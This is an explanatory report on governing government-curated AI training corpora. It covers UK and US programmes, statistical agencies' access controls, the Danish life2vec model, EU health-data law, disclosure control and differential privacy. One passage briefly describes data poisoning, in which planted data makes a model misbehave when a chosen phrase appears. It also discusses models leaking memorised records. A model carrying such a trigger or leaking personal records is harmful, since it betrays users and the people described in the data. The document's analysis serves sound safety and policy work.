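# Governing government-curated AI training data: safety, provenance and privacy

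## What is a government-curated training corpus?

A government-curated training corpus is a body of data that a public authority assembles, funds or selects for training artificial intelligence (AI) models. Almost anything a state holds can go into one, including parliamentary debates, scanned letters from a city archive, hospital records and readings from a fusion experiment. Public bodies gathered most of this material for other reasons, much of it before anyone thought of training a model on it. Some of it came from people who had little choice about providing it, as with tax returns, and who were given promises about who would see it.

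National statistical agencies, the offices that run censuses and publish unemployment figures, have worked under promises like these for decades. They have methods for letting outsiders use sensitive data without exposing the people in it, and for documenting where data come from. Governments now want to train AI on similar material. It isn't obvious how many of those methods will still work, and much depends on what training does to the data.

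### What training does to data

Builders measure a training corpus in tokens, the short strings of characters that software cuts text into before a language model can learn from it. A token is often a whole word and sometimes a piece of one. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (Van Oort, Brinkkemper et al., 2026) reports that the Creative Commons-licensed pages in seven crawls of the public web included 2.8 million Dutch documents. These held 2.76 billion tokens, or a little under 1,000 per document. Common Corpus, a large international collection of permissively licensed text, holds around 2 trillion tokens, which at the same rate would be about two billion web pages.

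Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The model reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the right token slightly more likely next time. It repeats this across the whole corpus. A model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills a file of about 14 gigabytes. Nobody can open that file and locate a particular letter or medical record, because each document has shifted a great many weights by a tiny amount. Even so, a model can retain specific passages well enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. Because of this possibility, Van Oort and colleagues assumed, for licensing purposes, that a model might count as a derivative work of its training text.

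Fine-tuning comes afterwards and adjusts the same weights in much the same way, but on a smaller set of chosen examples. It can train the model to answer questions, for example, or to handle the vocabulary of nuclear engineering. Public data can enter at either stage. In August 2026, the US Department of Energy invited outsiders to contribute to a science model called Genesis-Science-1, with deadlines of 14 August for pretraining contributions and 25 August for fine-tuning contributions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

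A model's owner has to decide how to let people use it. One option is to release the weights. Anyone who downloads them can then run, copy and retrain the model, and the owner cannot take them back. The alternative is a hosted model, where the weights stay on the operator's machines and users send in questions and get answers. The operator can keep logs, refuse some requests and switch the model off.

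The Department of Energy is doing both. The Department of Energy (2026) plans to release a family of open-weight models, starting with Genesis-Science-1, which the company Arcee is developing with it. The department's research teams use other models through a hosted service, which the American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* describes as open only to approved projects, each with an allocation of use. If someone finds that a hosted model is revealing patients' names, the operator can withdraw it the same day, but the department cannot withdraw copies of released weights that other people have already downloaded.

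Publishing the corpus is a separate decision. The Dutch GPT-NL model was trained on both a public corpus and specially licensed text that its builders keep private.

### Four kinds of corpus

Government corpora differ most in who or what the data describe, and that largely settles what can go wrong.

Open public documents and archives are the easiest case. The research organisation TNO and its partners compiled the Dutch GPT-NL corpus, which holds 36 billion tokens of Dutch in 21 collections, including archive material at least 100 years old. They used only permissively licensed text, and anyone can download the corpus.

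Cultural collections raise harder questions about rights. Quebec's national library, Bibliothèque et Archives nationales du Québec, is going ahead with a plan for a database of cultural and government content for training AI. The aim, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec's national library advances AI training database*, is to improve what AI systems understand of Quebec society, its culture and Indigenous languages. A national library's holdings probably include much that is still in copyright, and Indigenous communities may have views about who should train on their languages. The motive is understandable, though, because existing corpora can contain little modern text in smaller languages. Common Corpus has only about 8 billion tokens of Dutch, 0.4% of the total, and most of that is text from the Dutch royal library that is some 140 years old. If speakers of smaller languages leave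 the matter to the market, they may get models with outdated vocabulary.

Linked personal records are different because each describes a living person. Microdata is the statistical term for data with one record per person, household or firm. Linking joins the records that different bodies hold on the same person. A record of a hip operation fits thousands of people, but once it is linked to the patient's occupation, schooling and a court appearance, it may fit only one. Britain's Health Data Research Service is the current example. The UK government's *National Data Library* (2026), a progress update from January, describes it as a secure single access point to regional and national health datasets, with up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. The plan then was to begin delivery by December 2026 and have the service fully operational in December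 2030.

The service itself provides access to data, which become a training corpus only when an approved project trains a model on them. It is a short step from access to training, since the government already pairs Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer, with the Genomics England Research Environment, a secure cloud platform for clinical and genomic data, so that researchers can run advanced AI models on the data in place.

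The US Genesis Mission is the largest effort to turn scientific data into training material. Scientific data mostly describe things such as plasmas, alloys, power grids and proteins, so privacy matters less than it does for data about people. But some measurements are dual-use data, meaning that they serve legitimate research and could also give a model seriously harmful capabilities.

Real programmes cross these boundaries. Quebec's library plans to combine government documents with cultural works. South Korea's AI Hub and India's AIKosh, which are state-backed portals for AI development datasets, each list several kinds. In July 2026 the Genesis Mission added a biomedical arm, announced in the NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026). The NIH is the main US funder of medical research, which uses a lot of data about people.

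### The UK National Data Library

Despite its name, the National Data Library does not yet hold a collection of data, and its present service differs from the plan.

The government announced over £100 million for the programme in June 2025, according to the UK government's *Platforms to share and use data*. By January 2026 it had five pilot projects, called kickstarters. Two of them use material that identifies few people or none. One would make legal data from the National Archives ready for AI systems, so that small firms could get cheap legal guidance, and the other would put Met Office weather and climate data to wider use, alongside AI tools and computing time. The other three involve data about people's lives. One explores connecting data on household earnings, benefits and energy use to find families who need help with their bills. Another looks at sharing information between services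 so that people with long-term health conditions don't have to keep repeating themselves, and a third would bring together scattered data on adult social care. The programme therefore covers both court judgments and the finances of individual households, and a rule strict enough for household finances would be unreasonably strict for court judgments.

The National Data Library that opened to the public in June 2026 was much narrower. Wray's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* describes a makeover of data.gov.uk, the government's open data portal, which dates from 2010. (The official page for the library's advisory group gives June 2025 as the launch date, but that was when the funding was announced.) The UK government's *Faster support for children to get school ready* describes a further pilot, launched at the same time, to explore ways to connect data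 from health visiting, education and childcare. In James O'Malley's interview for *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*, the minister likewise explained the library's purpose using the example of parents struggling with departments that cannot communicate with one another. Joining up services is a good aim, but it is different from training AI. The January update does, however, list AI development among the uses of the data.

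The library holds very little data itself. It links to open data that public bodies publish elsewhere (Lanman and Panayotova, *The National Data Library*, 2026). In October the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many datasets the library had made available to accredited researchers and to commercial developers, and how long a request for access typically took. Stephanie Peacock, replying for the culture department, gave neither the split nor the waiting time, but said the library had over 80 new collection pages and listed over 46,000 other datasets (UK Parliament, *Research*, 2026). Anyone can retrieve most of these immediately, without the access request that Spencer's question assumed, though a few require a licence from the publisher.

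Links in an index can break. In June 2026 Lanman and Panayotova's team tested 250,260 links from 51,203 datasets and found possible errors in 89,217, more than a third. Often the data was gone because a council had merged or a hosting company had closed. The team has since removed 60,818 dead links and brought the failure rate down to about 7%. About 80% of the listings arrive through automated harvesters, which do not reliably convey when a dataset was created or last updated. These problems inconvenience people browsing the index, but they might also leave a developer who trains a model on such files unable to show, two years later, what data the model was trained on.

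The library's advisory group ended its work in September 2026, and the Government Chief Data Officer in the culture department is now responsible for the programme. Most of the legal and organisational work of connecting personal records remains to be done.

### The US Genesis Mission

The American programme was intended from the start to support AI training. In the White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), dated 24 November, President Trump told the Secretary of Energy to build a platform that would use federal scientific datasets "to train scientific foundation models" and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. A foundation model is a large pretrained model that others adapt to particular tasks. The secretary had 120 days to identify a first set of data and models, with metadata and provenance tracking, and to plan how to bring in datasets from other agencies,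 universities and approved companies. The order also calls for strict vetting of users and for outside collaborators to follow rules on classification, privacy and export control.

Part of this already existed. The Department of Energy runs national laboratories with supercomputers, particle accelerators and decades of stored results, and in October 2025 it had launched the American Science Cloud to connect them. Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026) calls the cloud the infrastructure layer for open science within the Genesis platform. It is federated, meaning it connects systems at separate sites under common rules. In *Intro to AmSC for HEP*, a talk to physicists in May, Childers (2026) described a central register for all the department's data and a login that only the department's laboratories could use.

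The order gave the secretary 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to "seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability" for at least one scientific challenge. On 22 July the department showed the platform to a full hotel ballroom in Washington. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that the demonstration was a pre-recorded video, that it came after several delays, and that some of the audience felt let down. The department also announced that 278 research teams would get access. If a demonstration is enough, the department met the deadline a month early, and the order only required it to try. But a recording can't establish that outside scientists were doing real work on the platform, and the department does not seem to have formally declared that it had reached initial operation. The fairest description is probably that the department showed the platform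 on time and is opening it gradually.

Access has since widened slightly. After the July awards, the American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* still limited use to first-phase Genesis teams approved for the hosted models. By the first anniversary in November, the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) reported 297 research projects at 369 institutions, 20 participating agencies and a new supercomputer, Lux.

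Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, told Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, that "a huge amount of effort" was still necessary to make existing datasets AI-ready. This work is dull and expensive. It includes settling on units and formats, labelling columns, and recording which instrument produced a reading and how someone later corrected it. Funding for it is uncertain. The White House announced large federal commitments in July in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), and companies have pledged a further $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar support. Yet Congress had not passed the mission's 2027 budget by late November. Both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and Senate appropriators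 were recommending up to about $468 million for Genesis work.

The mission vets the people who access its data, but it also plans to release some of its models' weights publicly. This is harmless if it trains those models only on open data. If it also uses controlled data, vetting won't protect any of that data that can be recovered from the weights.

### Why statistical agencies are the comparison

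Statistical agencies already face that last problem. They hold census returns, business accounts and often tax or health records, which the law requires them to keep confidential. They nevertheless let outside researchers work on the microdata, usually through controlled access, which limits use to approved people and projects under monitored conditions. Many agencies judge each application by a framework called the Five Safes, and many keep the data inside a trusted research environment, a secure computing facility that users cannot take the data out of. Agencies also publish tables and averages based on confidential records, and these must not allow a reader to work out one person's income or one firm's sales.

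Training a model on government records follows the same course as publishing a table from them. A public body holds the records, developers use them under certain conditions, and a product shaped by the records is released. A published model can expose someone just as a published table can, and agencies have spent decades studying how tables expose people.

The comparison with statistical releases has limits. A person can read a 200-cell table before it is published, which is impossible for a model with 7 billion weights. Statistical agencies worry a great deal about errors in their data but less about attackers deliberately planting records. They also rarely have to consider whether an accurate, properly anonymized figure could help someone build a weapon.

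This creates three risks. The first is leakage, in which a trained model may reveal text or records from its corpus, including facts about people who never knew they were in it. The second is poisoning, in which someone plants data in the corpus to make the model misbehave, perhaps only when a chosen phrase appears in the input. The third is misuse, which can happen without a breach or sabotage because accurate data from legitimate research can be enough to give a model abilities that help its users do serious harm.

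## How do statistical agencies control access, and can AI be trained under those controls?

Statistical agencies tend to offer the same survey or register in several versions, with stricter access requirements for versions that reveal more about individuals. Training a model usually takes many detailed records, so a developer who needs more than the public version will probably have to meet the strictest requirements.

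### From public files to locked rooms

The most open form of access is the public file, which is microdata that an agency has made less detailed so that it can let anyone download it. The agency might replace exact job titles with ten broad occupations, or record every large income as "more than $250,000". Both examples come from *Protecting Privacy and Confidentiality While Providing Access to Data for Research Use*, a 2017 review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Anyone can train a model on a public file, and the agency has little control over what happens afterwards.

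A query system answers questions about data without giving people the records. In 2017 the National Center for Education Statistics, the US agency for data on schools, ran three of these. Users could request a table or a correlation through a website, and two of the systems could also fit a simple regression. All three used data that the agency had already altered slightly. The National Center for Health Statistics let researchers submit their own programs. Its system scanned each program for forbidden commands, ran it on the real records, scanned the results and returned them within minutes. If the scan found a possible problem, a staff member looked at the results, usually within a few hours. A researcher could in principle submit a program that trains a model, but the weights would probably not be released, because neither the scanner nor the staff member could read them.

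Under a licence, researchers hold the records at their own institution. Applicants to the education agency had to show why they needed the data, supply affidavits from everyone who would work with them, and write a security plan. An official authorised to bind the university signed the licence. Licensees accepted unannounced inspections, let the agency review their results before publication, and promised to return or destroy the data at the end, "along with any derived files". A trained AI model is arguably a derived file, in which case the licensee would have to delete the model the project was meant to produce.

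The strictest level is the trusted research environment, which users must enter to work with the data. In the US, these environments are the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, secure Census Bureau facilities hosted by universities and other research institutions. There were 24 in 2017. Statistics Denmark instead lets approved researchers log in to a secure server remotely. This is the level at which agencies hold the linked records of whole populations and most often apply the Five Safes.

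### One project through the Five Safes

Suppose an economist at an American university wants to know whether people who lose their jobs are more likely to develop a chronic illness. She needs health-survey answers from the National Center for Health Statistics linked, person by person, to employment records from the Census Bureau, so she applies to use them at a research data centre. Outside researchers can sometimes link data there that the agencies cannot legally link themselves. The Five Safes framework divides the decision on her application into five parts.

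"Safe projects" concerns the purpose of her research. Each agency that supplies data to the centres runs its own review, so she has to pass two. US law allows the records to be used only for statistical purposes, which roughly means studying groups, and her question qualifies. Britain's Administrative Data Research Network, which brokered access to government records at the time, had more explicit criteria. A project had to be feasible and non-commercial, have scientific merit and ethical approval, and benefit the public.

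"Safe people" concerns whether the agency can trust the researcher. The Census Bureau runs a background check and gives her "special sworn status", which requires her to swear to protect the confidentiality of the people in the data for life. Deliberate disclosure of confidential statistical data is a felony, with a penalty of $250,000, five years in prison, or both. Most environments also train their users, partly so they know what kinds of results will pass the final check.

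Safe settings concerns the room and the computers the researcher uses. The researcher works on computers behind the Census Bureau's firewall, and the records stay there. The National Academies' *Toward a 21st Century National Data Infrastructure* (2024) recommends logging and auditing what all users do, including the most trusted. When researchers work remotely, the agency has to rely more on rules. Statistics Denmark's *Rules for working with microdata* permits work from home, but nobody outside the project, including colleagues and family, may see the screen.

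Safe data concerns whether she gets more data than she needs. She never sees names. She can ask for employment histories, diagnoses and a few background variables such as age. If she also wants to know what people said about their religion, she'll have to explain why.

"Safe outputs" concerns what the researcher takes away. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* (Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a table that would reveal that the only female accountant in Cornwall had died of a new Covid variant. In the American centres, her results are checked for such disclosures before she receives them, though the 2024 National Academies volume describes the rules for this as rather ad hoc. Denmark leaves more of the checking to the researcher. Its system scans outgoing files for anything that looks like microdata, but Statistics Denmark's guide to taking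 files out, *Vejledning til hjemsendelse af filer*, warns users that the scan is only an aid and that they are still responsible for checking the files.

Once her tables have passed, she writes her paper, and from then on anybody can read it.

Agencies can offset a weakness on one of the five tests by being stricter on another. Licensed records are kept in a university office, a weaker setting than a research data centre, so the education agency compensated with inspections and a signature that bound the whole institution. Doing badly on one test therefore doesn't rule out AI training, but if training weakens several at once, the agency may have nothing left to offset them with.

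### The same tests applied to a training run

Now suppose that a colleague of the economist wants to train a model on the same records.

If a model has one job, such as spotting early tumours in scans, the project test is no harder to apply than before. It is harder to apply to general models, because "learn the patterns in working lives" isn't a research question, and pretraining is attractive precisely because people can decide later what to use the model for. A reviewer can't weigh the public benefit of uses that nobody has thought of yet. It seems sensible for an agency to treat pretraining as one project and require a fresh application for each later use, but it can enforce this only while it controls the model.

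The people test works less well for a related reason. The oath binds the economist and her colleague, but not a stranger who downloads the colleague's model. It doesn't bind readers of a published table either, but unlike a table, a model can be used to answer new questions. Ritchie and colleagues also think vetting matters more than it used to. Hiding a stolen record in a page of regression results is difficult and hardly worth the trouble, and they knew of no evidence that anyone in a trusted research environment had tried. A large file of model weights has far more room to hide data, and a whole medical image or genome may be worth stealing. One control they suggest is to allow only the most trusted researchers to use machine learning.

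Secure environments grew up around statistical software that runs comfortably on modest machines. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that the operator normally decides how much computing power a user gets, and that users cannot import outside data without permission. These limits are part of the protection, because a user with little computing power and no outside data has few ways of identifying people in the data. AI developers need the limits relaxed because they want racks of specialised processors and want to import other people's code, often along with a pretrained model. The operator has to inspect each import or take it on trust.

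The data test seems to conflict most directly with AI training, because it allows access only to the variables a project needs, while developers want all the data an agency has. A developer can argue that a model that learns from all the data needs all of it. There is some evidence for this from Denmark, where a model of people's lives kept getting more accurate as its builders added more kinds of data. But if an agency accepts that argument, the test no longer excludes any data.

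Training a model can require data on fewer people than it first appears. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports a model of life courses that beat traditional methods across 18 prediction tasks using data on only about 65,000 people. The data came from panel surveys, which question the same people year after year. The model adapts an existing language model, whereas training a model of this type from scratch takes far more data. Using an existing language model therefore makes the data test easier to meet, but inside a secure environment it would make the setting test harder, because the operator would have to let in billions of weights from outside.

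The output test suffers most, because nobody can read through the weights.

### life2vec, a model that stayed inside

The Danish model life2vec shows that training under these controls is possible. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) trained it on national registers held by Statistics Denmark. The registers cover about six million residents, of whom 3,252,086 remained after the team filtered for age, complete records and residence in Denmark at the end of 2015. Names, addresses and personal identity numbers were removed before the team started work. The data stayed within the agency, which logged all use of them.

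The model processes records of a person's life much as a language model processes text. Each event becomes a short sentence of tokens. A month's pay, for example, might become one token each for the job, industry, municipality and income, with income divided into 100 bands. A hospital visit becomes a token for the diagnosis, drawn from 704 categories, plus one or two for the kind of admission. In pretraining, the model learned to fill in hidden tokens and to tell whether events were in the right order. The team then fine-tuned it for particular predictions.

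The model predicted whether a person would die in the four years after 1 January 2016. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, which was 11% above the best of the older methods. It also weakly predicted people's answers to questions about how outgoing they were. The registers don't record personality, so the model must have inferred these answers from data such as jobs, incomes and diagnoses.

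The training run was tiny by AI standards. The supplement to the version published in January 2024, *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, includes a model card, a standard summary of what a model is for. The card lists 30 rounds of pretraining with 30,000 life histories in each, or 900,000 in all. No history was longer than 2,560 tokens, so pretraining used at most 2.3 billion tokens, about a sixteenth the size of the Dutch GPT-NL corpus. The team had set aside 2,276,460 people for training, so pretraining can have used at most 40% of them. Even a project that seems to have trained on a whole nation may therefore have been able to request fewer records.

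The project met the setting test with 26 core software packages, one of them customised, and with Statistics Denmark as a partner, whose Data Science Lab was one of the three organisations behind the model. An outside company might have found it harder to get permission to install the same software.

The code for life2vec is public, but the weights are available only through Statistics Denmark's research scheme, the same scheme through which researchers apply for the records. Under its model card, the model is "Not for public use or distribution", and its intended users are academics based in Denmark and the agency's own staff. It may not be used to judge specific individuals or be deployed in any government or private institution. Savcisens and colleagues add that nobody may use the model to extract individual records it might have memorised.

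In effect, the agency treats the weights like microdata. This deals with most of the strains, because everyone who uses the model has been vetted, each new use can be a new project, and the output check applies to the model's predictions, which a person can read. But a hospital can't use life2vec to help a patient. That restriction was acceptable for a team producing a research paper, but it would not be for a government that wants a model its citizens can use.

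### More computing power for secure environments

The shortage of computing is the easiest of these problems to solve with money. Britain's pairing of Isambard-AI with the Genomics England Research Environment is an early example. The UK government also plans to link its next national supercomputer, which has £750 million of public funding, to a data facility at the University of Edinburgh's computing centre, and Isambard-AI to another new facility that ministers call a "British Library for the AI age". Brännvall and colleagues expect that training in controlled environments may become more common in the EU too, as publicly supported "AI factories" widen access to computing.

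Faster machines help only with the setting test. The government's January 2026 update describes what researchers will be able to run on the data but omits the terms on which they could take a trained model away, which probably matter more for patients.

### What European law will allow

The European Union has gone furthest in writing such terms into law. Its regulation on the European Health Data Space came into force in March 2025, and the main provisions apply from March 2029. The regulation requires hospitals, registries and other holders of health data to make the data available for secondary use, meaning purposes other than treating the patient. Each member state must set up at least one health data access body to decide who gets the data. Patients have a right to opt out.

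The regulation lists training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including AI systems, as a permitted purpose, and companies can apply as well as universities. But it permits this only as part of scientific research related to health or care. That research must contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and must aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. A developer of diagnostic software would have a good case, much better than that of a company that wanted hospital records to improve a general chatbot. European law therefore gives reviewers some basis for judging applications to train a model.

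An applicant must name every person who will see the data, explain the intended use and its benefit, and describe the safeguards. Two further requirements are particularly relevant to AI training. The applicant must say what tools and computing resources the work needs, and describe any datasets of its own that it wants to bring in. The access body then supplies anonymised data if that is enough for the purpose. Otherwise, it supplies pseudonymised data, in which codes replace the patients' identities and only the access body or a trusted third party can link the codes back to patients.

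The access body has three months to decide on a complete application and can take three more. It then requests the data from the holders and has two months after receiving them to make them available. An applicant could therefore wait eight months, plus the time the holders take to deliver the data. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once, by up to ten more.

Users do all their work in a secure processing environment. They may download only non-personal data, and the access body reviews each download request. They can therefore take a model out only if its weights do not count as personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, took the view in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant for every person concerned. As Brännvall and colleagues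 point out, the board's draft guidelines of July 2026 call for testing but do not include instructions for designing a test or deciding how far to rely on the result.

The regulation sets fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for taking personal health data out of a secure environment. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is up to €400 million. If the company exported a model that later turned out to contain patients' records, it could presumably face a fine on this scale, although a regulator would consider whether it had acted deliberately.

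The regulation also bans using the data for marketing, to deny someone insurance or a job, or to develop harmful products such as weapons. These bans apply to health data obtained under a permit. If an access body has accepted that a model is non-personal and released it, the bans probably would not apply to an insurer that later uses the model. The insurer would still have to obey other laws, including the EU's AI Act.

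### The case against controlled access

Many researchers regard these systems as an obstacle, and they have good examples. *Access to data for research*, a set of case studies from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, describes how Mireia Crispin builds AI tools to match women with ovarian cancer to the treatment most likely to help them. At Cambridge's main hospital trust, only a few people may handle the protected patient data that researchers need, which causes long delays. To add patients from elsewhere, her team has to approach hospitals one at a time, each with its own rules and data systems, and even then "there's no guarantee that you're ever going to get the full data". She found the same kind of work much more straightforward in the United States. If tools like hers work, patients die because of the delays, and these deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can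 name the patients.

Most of the difficulties Crispin describes, however, come from having many custodians, and few come from the Five Safes. Her team needs a new agreement each time data move between the health service and the university, which would be a nuisance even if the data were not very sensitive. A single point of access would remove much of this work without weakening any safeguard. Europe's regulation allows one application to cover several countries, and Britain is planning its Health Data Research Service along similar lines. The Cambridge researchers aren't asking to remove the controls either, and one thing they want from the National Data Library is a trusted research environment with the data, software and computing power in one place.

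A single access point does not help if it has no data to provide. Britain's Administrative Data Research Network struggled to obtain some datasets because no law required departments to share them. The European regulation requires data holders to supply data, and access bodies can fine them for each day of delay.

Controlled access is also expensive, and it tends to favour people already inside the system. Staff have to read applications, prepare data and check results, and when agencies run analyses by hand for outsiders, costs rise with demand. European access bodies will charge fees. A licence from the US education agency required the backing of an academic or research institution, which excluded small companies and people working alone. Statistics Denmark's *Introduktion til Forskningsservice i Danmarks Statistik* (2018) says that the agency does not authorise foreign research institutions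 because it can't effectively guarantee data security abroad, so a foreign researcher has to join an authorised Danish group. This exclusion follows directly from the "safe people" principle, since an oath or a contract is worth little where the agency can't enforce it.

The unfairness could be worse with AI, because if only a few well-connected laboratories can train on a nation's health records, they may end up with products that nobody else can build. Governments could reduce this unfairness by paying small teams' computing costs and fees. The European regulation lets access bodies prioritise public institutions over private ones, which helps universities but makes start-ups wait longer.

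Another complaint is that applicants who are refused without explanation cannot tell whether their proposal was dangerous, badly written or just inconvenient. The European rules are a clear improvement because they require access bodies to publish every application they receive and, within 30 working days of a decision, each permit or refusal, with the reasons for any refusal. The public will be able to see who is training models on health records and for what purpose. Some secrecy will remain inside the environment because, as the 2024 National Academies volume notes, blocking a query based on what is in the confidential data can itself reveal something about the data.

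There is little evidence that the controls work. By 2017 inspectors had caught some of the US education agency's licensees being careless, but nobody had documented an unlawful disclosure of the data. That is encouraging, but it covers one programme, nearly a decade ago, and an agency won't always find out that a file has been copied. The government's own systems had a worse record in the same period. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management reported the theft of 21.5 million people's personnel records, including 5.6 million digitised fingerprints. Vetting researchers doesn't stop an intruder from breaking into the computers that hold the records. Linking more datasets makes such a theft more damaging, and a data facility next to a national supercomputer would be an obvious target.

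## How does disclosure control work, and does it protect people named in text?

Before the economist's tables leave the research data centre, staff check that nobody could use them to work out facts about a particular person. Methods that prevent this are called disclosure control, and agencies also apply them to their own publications. Statisticians designed them for numbers in rows and columns, but many government training corpora consist of text.

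### Rules for tables and microdata

A cell is one entry in a table, such as the number of widowed men under 35 in a village. If the entry is 1, the man's neighbours know who he is and may find his income in the next column. Agencies therefore set a minimum cell count, perhaps five, and don't publish anything based on fewer people.

This is not enough for business statistics, because a cell can cover many firms and still expose one of them. Suppose seven cement makers have combined sales of £100 million. The largest sold £80 million, the second £15 million and the other five £5 million between them. The second firm can subtract its own sales from the total and conclude that the largest sold at most £85 million, which is about 6% above the true figure. Under a dominance rule, the agency withholds any total in which the largest one or two firms account for more than a set share, such as 75%.

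Suppression means withholding a number. If a table lists 50 pupils in three groups and shows 27, 20 and a blank, a reader can work out that the blank is 3. The agency therefore has to blank out a second, harmless number to protect the first, and often more in other rows because the columns have totals too. Rounding every count to the nearest five loses less information, and a reader still can't tell 3 from 7.

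Microdata need other methods. Top-coding, which agencies use for large incomes in public files, replaces every value above a limit with the limit. Swapping exchanges some details between similar records, such as the locations of two households, so that someone who finds a match can't be sure it is genuine. The National Academies point out that if an agency swaps 1% of records, 99% are still where an attacker expects them, but if it swaps a large share, it destroys the relationships that researchers want to study.

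### Two harmless totals

These rules can all fail when someone combines tables. A hypothetical agency never publishes a total for fewer than five people. One of its tables gives the combined income of the ten adults on a small street as £412,300. Another, from a study of people of working age, gives the combined income of the nine adults under 65 as £365,900. Both totals pass the rule, but the difference between them, £46,400, is the exact income of the one resident who is 65 or over.

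Rounding both totals to the nearest £1,000 gives little protection, because the difference is then £46,000 and the true figure is within £1,000 of it. If both are rounded to the nearest £10,000, the difference is £40,000 and the true figure could be anywhere from £30,000 to £50,000. This gives some protection, although a third table might narrow the range.

An agency can look for such pairs of tables before it publishes. A computer can check all 499,500 pairs in a set of a thousand tables, but not all the larger combinations, because there are far too many. Other bodies may also publish tables from the same records without telling the agency.

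### Rebuilding the records

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, proved that this problem has no complete solution. They considered a database with one secret yes-or-no fact per person, such as whether someone receives a benefit. An agency answers questions like "how many people in this group receive it?", and each answer may be wrong by up to some number E.

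An attacker can go through every possible list of who receives the benefit and discard any whose counts differ from any of the agency's answers by more than E. The true list always remains. Any other remaining list may wrongly mark some people as recipients. The true count for that group is zero, so the agency's answer was at most E. The list counts everyone in the group as a recipient, and its count is within E of that answer, so the group has at most 2E members. By the same reasoning, the list wrongly leaves out at most 2E people, so it is wrong about at most 4E people in total. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, every remaining list is right about at least 96% of them.

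This version of the attack needs an answer about every possible group, which is too many to be practical. Dinur and Nissim also found a fast version, in which the number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of people. It works when the errors are well below the square root of the population, which is about 32 for 1,000 people and 1,000 for a million. To be safe from this attack, an agency must therefore publish fewer statistics or accept larger errors.

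The US Census Bureau tested whether its published 2010 census tables hid the people counted in them. In *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*, Abowd and colleagues (2023) treated 34 of the tables as a set of equations and computed individual records that would produce them. Each record gave a person's census block (the smallest area in the statistics), sex, age, race and ethnicity. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could verify from the published tables alone that every reconstructed record was correct. The Bureau had swapped some records before publishing, but had otherwise assumed that adding people up into tables would hide them.

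### What differential privacy promises

Dinur and Nissim's result led to a different approach, in which the agency decides how much anyone may learn about one person and then adds enough random noise to guarantee it. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2006, is the standard way of stating the guarantee. A procedure M satisfies it if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

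D and D′ are two datasets that are identical except that one lacks one person's data. S is any set of possible results, and the inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. This means any published result must be almost as likely without a given person's data as with it. The number ε (epsilon) sets how close the two likelihoods must be, and a smaller ε means more protection.

Suppose an employer thinks there is a 1% chance that a job applicant is in a dataset from an addiction clinic, and knows every other record in it. The employer's odds are 1 to 99. With δ at zero, a published result can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1 that factor is about 2.7, so the employer's estimate can rise to at most 2.7%. At ε = 8 the factor is about 2,981, and the estimate can rise to about 97%.

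For a simple count, the agency can meet the guarantee by adding noise with an average size of 1/ε, drawn from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. The table shows how much each level reduces accuracy.

| ε | Most that the odds can multiply by | Highest a 1% belief can go | Average error in one count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 10 people |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 1 person |
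| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 55 | 36% | 0.25 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 0.125 |

An error of ten people doesn't matter in a city of 400,000 but makes a count for a street useless. Incomes are harder to protect than counts, because one person can change a total a lot. If the agency caps incomes at £200,000, the noise at ε = 1 averages £200,000. This would hide the older resident in the example above but also make the street's total useless. For 100,000 workers who earn £40,000 on average, the same noise is 0.005% of the total.

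The other parameter, δ (delta), allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the dataset. Otherwise, a procedure that published one randomly chosen person's complete record could satisfy the definition.

Differential privacy limits only what others can learn about a person because that person's data was included. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who weren't in the study, and differential privacy doesn't prevent this. European regulators take a similar approach in their draft guidelines on anonymisation, which Brännvall and colleagues discuss. Under these guidelines, an inference that someone could draw from the population at large does not count against treating the data as anonymous.

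### How releases add up

Differential privacy also gives agencies a way to deal with differencing, because the privacy losses from separate releases add up in a known way. Two releases with parameters ε₁ and ε₂ together satisfy the guarantee with ε₁ + ε₂, and the δs add up too. One release at ε = 0.5 can raise a 1% belief to about 1.6%. Ten such releases have a combined ε of 5 and can raise it to 60%.

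Adding up the ε values of many small releases overstates the total privacy loss, because the noise in different releases partly cancels out what an attacker gains. A thousand releases at ε = 0.01 add up to 10, but a more careful calculation gives about 1.8 if the agency accepts a δ of one in a million.

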